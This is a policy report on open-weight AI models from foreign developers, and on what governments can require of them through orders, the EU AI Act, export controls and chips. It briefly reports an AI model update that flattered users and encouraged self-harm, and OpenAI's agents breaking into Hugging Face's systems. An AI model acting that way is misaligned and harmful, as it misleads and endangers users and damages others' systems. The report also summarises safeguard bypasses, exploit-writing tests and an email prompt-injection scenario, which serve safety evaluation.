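# Open-weight AI models from abroad: what governments can require of their developers, and why released models are hard to fix

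## What publishing a model's weights gives away

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and the French company Mistral and a few American firms publish others. If the developer is in another country, a government that finds something wrong with a model has little power to make the developer act. People also already have copies of the model, which keep working whatever the developer does next. Most current cases involve Chinese models and American or European governments, but a Chinese regulator worried about a model from California would have the same problems.

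### Closed and open release

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a program must load onto suitable hardware before the model can run. The developer of a closed model keeps that file on servers that it controls or authorises. Customers type into a chat page, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and they receive only the model's answers. The developer of an open-weight model uploads the file to a host, a site that stores weights for download, such as Hugging Face or ModelScope.

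Some closed developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, without giving them the weights. A few developers publish their training data and code along with the weights, although the weights alone are enough to run and change a model. Most developers who release weights don't publish the data and code, so "open source" is usually the wrong name for their models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none comes with the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

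Someone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model with no connection to the developer. They can fine-tune it for legal drafting, a minority language or fraud. They can quantise it, storing each weight at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They can also pass it on, changed or unchanged. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded the Chinese company's model from Hugging Face, chose a quantised version and ran it on its own cloud servers, without sending any requests to Z.ai.

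The biggest models, such as Mistral Large 4 with its trillion parameters, are still too large to run on ordinary computers, but smaller models soon become as capable. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match what the best AI systems could do a year earlier or less.

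### What becomes of the developer's controls

The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, block some requests, ban customers, change the model and withdraw it. It can do this only because requests pass through its servers.

| Control | Closed model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can search requests for signs of misuse | The developer sees nothing |
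| Filters on requests and answers | They run on servers the user cannot reach | The user decides whether to install them and can switch them off |
| Identity checks and account bans | The developer chooses its customers and can cut them off | The user needs no account |
| Updates | One change on the servers reaches every user | Each holder decides whether to fetch the new version |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | The developer can stop offering downloads; existing copies still work |
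| Trained refusal | Users can try to talk the model round but cannot edit it | It comes with the copy, and the user can remove it |

A model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests is the only safeguard here that is contained in the weights themselves. It stops people who use the model unmodified, but not those prepared to alter the weights. CAISI therefore treats its tests of GLM-5.2, which only tried to trick the model with prompts, as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. Developers' figures need the same caution. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of harmful requests on average, which it says is the highest rate among open models. It also warns, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), that the protections on its API do not automatically carry over to copies that customers host themselves.

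*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares OpenAI's ability to update and withdraw two of its models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published that August, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when the paper was written.

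Withdrawing a model still has some value. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that halting downloads slows a model's spread, and that a safer replacement can make the old model fall out of use sooner. Bengio and colleagues think removing a model from the main hosts is a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Motivated ones will look for a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere.

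The developer also keeps a legal claim. Moonshot's licence for its Kimi K3 model requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). This gives Moonshot some leverage over firms it can identify and locate, but very little over anyone else.

Someone else can sometimes apply the controls that the developer gives up. Many people use open-weight models through an inference provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it. The provider can log use, filter content and ban users, as the developer of a closed model can. But the developer no longer decides whether the provider does so, and customers who dislike one provider's rules can switch to another or run the model themselves.

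### Three kinds of flaw

If someone finds a fault after release, how much the developer's loss of control matters depends largely on whether the person holding the copy wants the fault fixed.

A user-harming flaw, such as vulnerability to agent hijacking, hurts the person running the model. For example, a company lets a model read and act on its email, and a stranger sends a message with buried instructions that make the model forward confidential files. CAISI tests for this in a simulated office, where it plants attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the publicly available attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. Against attacks that an automated system tailored to the model, GLM-5.2 seemed to hold out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as American closed ones. Users and companies that have built the model into a product want such flaws fixed, but it is difficult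 to make a fix and get it to them.

A misuse flaw lets the person running the model harm somebody else. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required it to build working attacks on known weaknesses in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It refused none of them, although it did refuse most requests that were openly malicious. The likely victims, their governments and perhaps the developer would consider this a flaw, but none of them controls a criminal's copy of the model. If the developer publishes a stricter version, a criminal who wants such attacks has no reason to switch to it and can keep using the old one.

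Other flaws lie outside the weights, in the software that loads or serves the model. For example, a bug in a loading program might let a malicious file run commands on the machine that opens it. Whoever maintains the program can fix the bug with an ordinary software update, without changing the weights. The maintainer isn't necessarily the model's developer, so it may not matter that the developer is abroad.

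Whether users want a model's weak refusals fixed depends on what they use it for. A bank that puts an open-weight model behind a customer chat window does not want strangers using it to write malware, and will gladly install a version that refuses more firmly. Someone running the model at home to write malware benefits from the weak refusals and has no reason to install that version.

### How capable the models are and how far they have spread

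This matters to governments largely because the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that they had trailed by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. The gap in score was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI's estimates are longer. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026, was roughly level with GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a lag of six months.

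Part of the disagreement may come from the tests. Questions from a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2 and 87% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On CAISI's own private programming test, the scores were 42% and 61%. A harder test could also widen the difference in scores, so the comparison doesn't prove that public questions were in the training data. But *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap, by almost a factor of two.

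Government testers have paid particular attention to computer attacks. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months in this area, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Epoch AI estimated in October that the newer GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months. Between those two estimates, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so success there is little evidence that a model could take over a well-guarded one. But the testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself once someone has given it initial access.

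PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 have since been released. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new closed flagships, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists alongside Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. Qwen4-Max is also closed, although Alibaba releases the weights of many other Qwen models. A company decides model by model whether to release weights, so its next model may be closed.

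Use is harder to measure than ability, because nobody can count the copies running on private machines. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, use Hugging Face's records instead. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American developers for 15.8%. The Chinese lead was much larger among derivatives, which people make by altering an existing model. Chinese models were the base for 63% of the derivatives new to the site in September 2025. These shares are more than a year old, and downloads are a rough measure of use, since a single copy may serve a million people or sit unused. The site has kept growing and had more than three million public models by autumn 2026, according to Hugging Face figures in *Open source*, a news digest from AIAIAI.FYI.

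### What people gain from open weights

Privacy is the most obvious benefit. A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send its records to anyone else. Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, for example, transcribes call recordings on a single graphics processor, so a bank can keep the recordings in-house.

Publishing weights also helps outside researchers, who can then look inside a model, alter it and see what stops working. They can study a closed model only through the access its owner grants. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. People are also more likely to find flaws when more of them examine a model, though Bengio and colleagues add that there is no guarantee. Defenders can use the models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier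 on capability. On safety, it didn’t* recounts how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. The same article quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks the defensive case is overstated because hospitals can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

Open-weight models can also cost less to use. Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on the AI evaluator Arena's list of text models and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The difference can be much greater. AIAIAI.FYI lists a million tokens (word fragments) of output at $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and $50 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, though Anthropic has since cut the price of its top model to $40. Open weights also let people build things that no large company would find worth selling. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of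 New Zealand that is making speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

Governments value open weights most for the independence from a supplier. iXBT reports that in June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI and Anthropic models, and that demand rose for European models outside American export control. A customer with weights on its own servers would not lose access to the model under such a restriction. Sharma thinks this independence is real but partial, because the user keeps the current model permanently but still depends on the developer for the next one, and often on foreign chips and cloud services to run it.

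The same independence that prevents a foreign government from cutting off a copy also prevents any government from recalling it if it turns out to be flawed. The remaining questions are who can make a developer in another country test a model before release, withhold it or publish a repaired version, and what action still helps once the copies exist.

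## Why direct orders rarely bind a developer abroad

A government can make a law that covers companies in other countries, but it generally can't send officials there to enforce it. International lawyers call the power to make such a law "jurisdiction to prescribe" and the power to carry it out "jurisdiction to enforce". The European Union, for example, can require a company in Beijing to test its models. If the company refuses, EU officials can't search its offices or seize money from its Chinese bank account without China's consent.

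Whether a foreign developer has to take an order seriously therefore depends on what it has within that government's reach. Courts can fine or jail its local staff and freeze its local property, police can seize its servers, and regulators can bar it from selling to local customers. Some laws also make foreign companies appoint a legal representative, whom officials can question and serve with documents. But a developer that publishes weights can reach users in a country without having staff, property, servers, sales or a representative there. It can upload a file in Beijing, and people in Germany or Ohio can download it the same day.

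Private legal claims are also hard to enforce abroad. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but people allegedly used the models for Chinese military purposes anyway (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). An American company has little hope of enforcing such a clause against a foreign army.

### The letter that switched off Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

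The US Commerce Department responded with a letter, which Anthropic received at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could access either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it complied the same day by switching both models off for everyone, though it disagreed with the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and argues that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people could use.

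The department's legal authority was doubtful. It had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that remote access to software was not an export. The letter restricted foreigners from every country, but it relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia. Other agencies had not reviewed the letter, according to S&P Global (2026), though the official in charge of export controls said no review was necessary. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued.

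None of this delayed the shutdown. Anthropic has its headquarters, leaders and much of its business in the United States, so it could not safely ignore the government while a court decided who was right. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners because the government asked it to, even without an order.

Commerce then used the restriction to get commitments from Anthropic. A further letter on 26 June let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also trained a new classifier,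 a smaller AI system that checks requests. The company says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

### The same letter, addressed to Moonshot

Two weeks later, on 16 July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 through its own service and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) page had a countdown clock. For those eleven days, outsiders could use Kimi K3 but did not have the weights, much as with a closed model. That was therefore the time for the American government to act if it had wanted to stop publication.

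Commerce would have needed a legal basis for controlling a model made in China, which might have depended on the chips Moonshot used to train it. Even if Commerce had found one and sent the letter, Moonshot's managers in Beijing could have ignored it. The department could have told Hugging Face, an American company, not to accept the file, but Moonshot could have uploaded it to ModelScope in China. Barring Americans from paying for Moonshot's service would have cost the company money but would not have stopped it from releasing the weights. Only someone with power over Moonshot's people or servers in China could have kept the weights private.

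American officials put pressure on Moonshot before it released the weights. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the White House accused the company of distillation, or training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Fable 5, and of improperly using Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Moonshot could face sanctions or be placed on the Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. Moonshot denied that distillation explained the model's performance and published the weights on the promised date.

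The threats concerned alleged theft of intellectual property, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that Washington told Moonshot to keep the weights private or test the model further, so releasing them was not quite defiance of an order. But fear of American sanctions evidently didn't make Moonshot hold them back. China's commerce ministry responded to the threats by accusing the United States of "AI hegemonism" and promising countermeasures, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. A Chinese company that obeyed a direct American order during such a dispute would have had to worry about how its own government would react.

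A letter would have been even less useful after 27 July. On the day of release, Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers already offered Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. If Moonshot had received the letter that evening and wanted to obey, it could have closed its own service and deleted the files from its Hugging Face page, but providers with their own copies could have kept selling access.

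Moonshot also could not have met the conditions that ended Anthropic's shutdown, except for customers of its own service. It could not have reported malicious activity on other people's computers, or made their owners install a classifier like Anthropic's. Threatening to reimpose controls would also have no effect on copies that the original controls never reached.

Moonshot's location and its decision to publish are separate obstacles. Being abroad protects a developer from orders before and after release, and publishing weights makes even a willing developer unable to carry out many of them. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on 9 June, the American government would have had full power over the company on 12 June, but almost none over the copies people had made in those three days. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3 closed, a letter from the American government would still have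 had little force, but Moonshot could have fixed or withdrawn the model at any time, and the Chinese government could have ordered it to.

Anthropic's own tests suggest that the June letter did little to keep the reported capability out of foreign hands. Kimi K2.7, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5's capability was not unusual, so independent tests would be better evidence. If the result is right, the government made American models unavailable for nearly three weeks over a capability that a downloadable Chinese model also had.

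The United States has also declined to make some rules that it might struggle to enforce. Its new safety review for advanced models is formally voluntary and apparently excludes open-weight models (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). Moonshot therefore had no duty, even on paper, to let American officials test Kimi K3 before release. The European Union has gone much further in writing rules for foreign developers.

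### When the EU AI Act covers a foreign developer

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024 with duties that start in stages, is the most ambitious attempt to regulate foreign AI developers. Article 2 applies it to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, as large language models can. Under the Act's definitions, supplying a model for free can count if it is part of a commercial activity, and the preamble mentions direct downloads as one way of placing a model on the market. A Chinese company that publishes weights for Europeans to download can therefore have duties under the Act even if it has no European customers.

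The Act covers even more activity abroad for AI systems, meaning products built with models. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services* gives the example of companies that run a system outside the Union but use its output inside. The Act can apply to them because lawmakers wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rules this way.

Providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation and tell companies that build on a model what it can and can't do. They must have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53 exempts some open-source models from the documentation duties. To qualify, the provider must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The provider must still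 have the copyright policy and publish the training summary.

A provider loses the exemption if its model poses systemic risk, which roughly means the model is capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must then test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as close to the leading closed models, so it probably falls into this category. Kimi K3 might not qualify for the exemption anyway, because its licence restricts large hosting businesses.

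Article 54 of the EU AI Act addresses the difficulty of reaching developers abroad. Before a provider outside the Union places a general-purpose model on the EU market, it must appoint an authorised representative inside the Union. The representative checks that the provider has prepared the technical documentation, keeps a copy and responds to requests from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

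A representative gives regulators a local contact and some paperwork, but no control over the developer's servers or what it publishes next. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk don't have to appoint one, and a provider that ignores the rest of the Act can ignore this duty too.

### What the Commission can do, and has done

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can require information from providers under Article 91 and, if their answers are inadequate, evaluate a model itself under Article 92. In extreme cases, it can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have extra time to comply, but Kimi K3 does not qualify because it came out almost a year after that date.

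The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, so a young developer could in principle be fined far more than 3% of its turnover.

In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests to two groups of companies, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some providers, including developers of the most advanced models, had to explain their security, outside testing and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office had to provide the summaries and explain how they complied with copyright law.

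Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests too, but did not name the Chinese firms. The Commission was still reviewing replies at that point, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports, and receiving a request does not mean that a company has broken the law. The public therefore does not know which Chinese developers answered, or how fully.

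Arab 48 also lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps providers show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Google both publish the weights of some models, so some foreign open-weight developers have signed. None of the five companies is Chinese, but the list is only partial. The press coverage also doesn't identify any Chinese developer that has appointed an authorised representative.

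By mid-October 2026, there was no record of a foreign open-weight developer being fined, ordered to recall a model or found in breach of these rules. Enforcement had begun only ten weeks earlier, and requests for information normally come before a formal investigation, so the lack of penalties is not much evidence that the rules don't work. But there is also no case yet of a Chinese developer changing an open-weight model because the Commission told it to.

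Staffing may slow enforcement. Before its new powers took effect, the AI Office had 40 of its 140 staff working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. They have to deal with many companies, some in countries where the Commission has no right to carry out inspections.

Testing is easier, because officials can download the weights like anyone else. The EU's Joint Research Centre is already evaluating Chinese open-weight models on its own secure servers, and LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports that the Centre made no special access or licensing arrangement with the developers. A developer's refusal to cooperate would not stop this work, but it would matter once the tests found something the developer needed to change.

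Suppose the Commission fined Moonshot for failing to test a model properly, and Moonshot refused to pay. The Commission could try to collect the fine from any money or property Moonshot had in the Union. Moonshot has been trying to rent more computing power in Europe, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, so it might have contracts there that it would not want to lose. If it had nothing in the Union, the Commission would need help from Chinese authorities, which Beijing's response to the American threats gives little reason to expect.

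### How much access to a large market is worth

A company that wants to do business in a country may still obey its government, even if that government can't force it to. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the United States to make compliance with its safety rules a condition of access to the American market for every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic. He argues that leaving open models out of the safety review gives away a bargaining advantage with China. The EU's rules rest on much the same idea, since companies that want European customers have a reason to answer the Commission's letters.

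This is a reasonable expectation for companies like Moonshot, which are trying to make a lot of money abroad. Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3 itself, and its licence terms for hosting companies let it earn from other people's copies. According to Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*, it was also preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, after a final funding round at a reported valuation of about $50 billion. Investors would presumably want to know about unpaid European fines or large markets where the company could no longer sell.

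Moonshot has already changed its plans because of a foreign rule. In November the United States announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Within days Moonshot had abandoned a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia chips in Indonesia, as The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports. But the rule made the chips harder to obtain without making Moonshot test or repair anything. It may delay the company's next big model, but it does not affect copies of Kimi K3.

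Threatening to withdraw market access is much less effective against a developer who earns nothing in the market. Consider a company in China that publishes weights but has no paid service, staff, property or representative in the EU. The Commission can order it to assess the model's risks and fine it if it doesn't, with a maximum fine of at least €15 million. The company can ignore both the order and the fine because it has no European sales to lose. Europeans can keep downloading the model unless the EU acts against hosts and users instead, which would mainly burden people in Europe.

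A model can be popular in a country without earning its developer much there. In October a leading German technology company announced that it was dropping Mistral's models in favour of Chinese open-source ones, LB.ua reports. If a company like that runs the weights on its own servers, it may pay the Chinese developer nothing. The developer might still cooperate because it wants a good reputation in Europe or hopes to sell something there later, but the Commission can't rely on that.

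Strict rules could lead a developer with few European customers to close its European service, because it might decide that testing, paperwork and the risk of a fine cost more than the sales are worth. If it continued to publish weights elsewhere, Europeans could still get the model, but the Commission would have less influence over the developer. A developer that earns a large share of its income in Europe is much less likely to leave.

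Even a company that badly wants access to a country's market can mostly offer changes to its future conduct. It can test its next model before release, or delay publication until it has fixed a problem. For models that are already public, it can release a new version and better documentation, but it can't promise that anyone will switch to the new version.

MacCarthy accepts that market access won't solve the whole problem. He thinks governments can reach the large hosts and cloud companies at home, and that the real gap is companies, facilities and customers abroad. He proposes cooperation between governments, especially with China, on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He notes that American and Chinese police already work together against child-abuse networks and online scam centres. Such an agreement would help with a developer like Moonshot because Beijing can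 enforce orders against it that Washington and Brussels can't.

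## Export controls, sanctions and chips

The American government can't order Moonshot to test a model, but it can try to deprive the company of what it needs to build the next one, including chips, investment and access to American models. Export controls are its main tool for this. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them under the Export Administration Regulations, which require a licence for sending certain goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. The regulations still apply to many American goods after they leave the country and also cover some foreign products made with American technology.

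These rules restrict what leaves the United States, whereas the worry about Chinese open-weight models is mostly that they come in. A company that trains a model in China and uploads the weights to ModelScope has exported nothing from the United States, and an American who downloads them is importing. The regulations also make an exception for anything that the public can freely obtain, which covers a Chinese model that somebody in Brazil downloads from the servers of Hugging Face, an American company.

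### Why published weights fall outside the rules

The regulations stop applying to software and technical knowledge once they are "published", meaning that the public can get them without restrictions on passing them on. Posting them on a public website is one way to publish them, according to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that two Chinese legal scholars, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, conclude that uploading weights to Hugging Face counts as publishing them. Kimi K3's licence sets extra terms for large hosts, so it might not meet the requirement that people can pass the model on without restrictions. But this would matter only if the regulations covered a model made in China.

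The US Commerce Department can choose to regulate files even after they are published. It already does this for some encryption software and for files that can be loaded directly into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun. It could do the same for model weights. That would give it power over American developers and hosts, but a Chinese company could keep publishing from China.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of Commerce, recognised this difficulty in *Geopolitical Considerations*. A country that prohibits open weights when others don't has to stop its own citizens from reaching foreign websites. American open models were ahead at the time, and the agency worried more about China using them for military purposes. It pointed out that open weights can undermine controls on chips, because a country that can download a good model doesn't need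 to buy all the chips used to train it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, BIS announced a rule that did control weights. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mainly governed how many advanced chips companies could send to which countries. It also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, as Mince (2025) explains in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*. This threshold was ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and no existing model reached it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

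The rule, as given in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also covered weights produced outside the United States on chips subject to US export controls, along with fine-tuned and quantised versions of those weights. If it had applied to open-weight models, BIS would have had a legal claim over a large Chinese model trained on Nvidia's best chips, but no way to enforce it in China.

But the rule exempted open-weight models. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the rule would not inhibit the publication of weights. In the official notice, quoted in the LessWrong post *The Open Weight Paradox*, BIS said it thought the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being.

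BIS also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, on the grounds that an enemy would have no reason to steal it. As open models improved, the exemption would cover more closed models. A Chinese company could in principle have removed the licence requirement for American companies' closed models by releasing a more capable open one.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS did not formally remove the control on weights until November 2026, although people often call the May 2025 announcement the rescission. Between those dates, the control remained in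 the regulations but nobody enforced it.

### What the Entity List did to Zhipu

BIS can also act against a particular company by putting it on the Entity List. The list is for foreign organisations that the government has reasonable cause to believe are acting, or might act, against American national security or foreign policy. Anyone sending a listed company something covered by the export regulations needs a licence.

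Zhipu, the Beijing company also known as Z.ai, has been on the Entity List since 16 January 2025. BIS added it and nine related firms because they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" through AI research, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025). The licence requirement covers every item subject to the regulations, and BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial. BIS did not give Zhipu's publication of model weights as a reason for the listing.

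A listing restricts what people can send to a company, but they can still receive things from it. It does not freeze Zhipu's money or prohibit Americans from buying its services. The regulations do not cover published software and research, so Zhipu can still use American open-source tools and the weights that OpenAI publishes. Americans can also download Zhipu's models. CAISI, which is part of the same department as BIS, downloaded GLM-5.2.

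Zhipu objected that the US decision to add it to the entity list had no factual basis. Zhang (2025) reported in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact* that the company also said it had all the core technology it needed and expected no substantial effect on its business. A company would probably want to reassure its customers even if it privately expected harm. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted some damage to business confidence and to Zhipu's work with foreign partners.

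Since the listing, Zhipu has released at least these open-weight models:

- GLM-4.5, in July 2025
- GLM-4.6, in September 2025
- GLM-4.7, in December 2025
- GLM-5, in February 2026
- GLM-5.2, in June 2026
- GLM-5.3, by autumn 2026

Putting a company on the Entity List does not stop it from releasing model weights. Zhipu continued to train models and release their weights after it was listed, and its GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out 17 months later.

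It is hard to tell whether the listing slowed Zhipu down, because nobody knows what the company would have built otherwise. Zhipu might have released GLM-5.2 six months earlier or trained a much larger model. Comparing it with unlisted Chinese developers doesn't help much, because they couldn't legally buy the most advanced American chips either. The listing therefore restricted Zhipu less than it would have restricted a French company. Zhipu could probably also rent chips in other countries, because BIS's guidance at the time was that selling computing capacity was not an export.

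Zhipu became more open after BIS listed it, but probably not because of the listing. Its flagship model in 2024 was closed. In an interview cited by Cheung and Wang, Li Zixuan, a director at the company, said the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's mind. Li did not attribute the change to the listing, but DeepSeek released R1 in the same month that BIS listed Zhipu, so the two influences are hard to separate from outside.

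### How chips limit later models

Chips probably matter more than the Entity List. Training a large model takes thousands of advanced chips working together for weeks or months, and developers need more for earlier experiments and for serving customers later. A developer with too few can train a smaller model, take longer or try fewer ideas. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for this reason.

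Chinese developers say the shortage is severe. Cheung and Wang report that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, which put it two years behind. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has said that the gap between Chinese and American models may not have narrowed. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. Chinese chips only partly make up for the shortage. Liang said that it takes four Huawei chips to match one Nvidia chip, and that China can't yet make enough of them.

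Liang gave his figures in remarks to investors, who may be more generous to a founder short of chips, and outsiders have no good way to check them. The best Chinese models trail the American frontier by only months, so if China really has a twentieth of the computing power, its developers must be making up for much of the shortage in other ways. They may use chips more efficiently, learn from published research, copy American models or rent chips abroad.

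Chinese customers commonly rented chips abroad because the rules were unclear. In October 2023 BIS prohibited exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. But it didn't say whether this covered a data centre in Malaysia that kept the chips and sold time on them to a Chinese customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the biggest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

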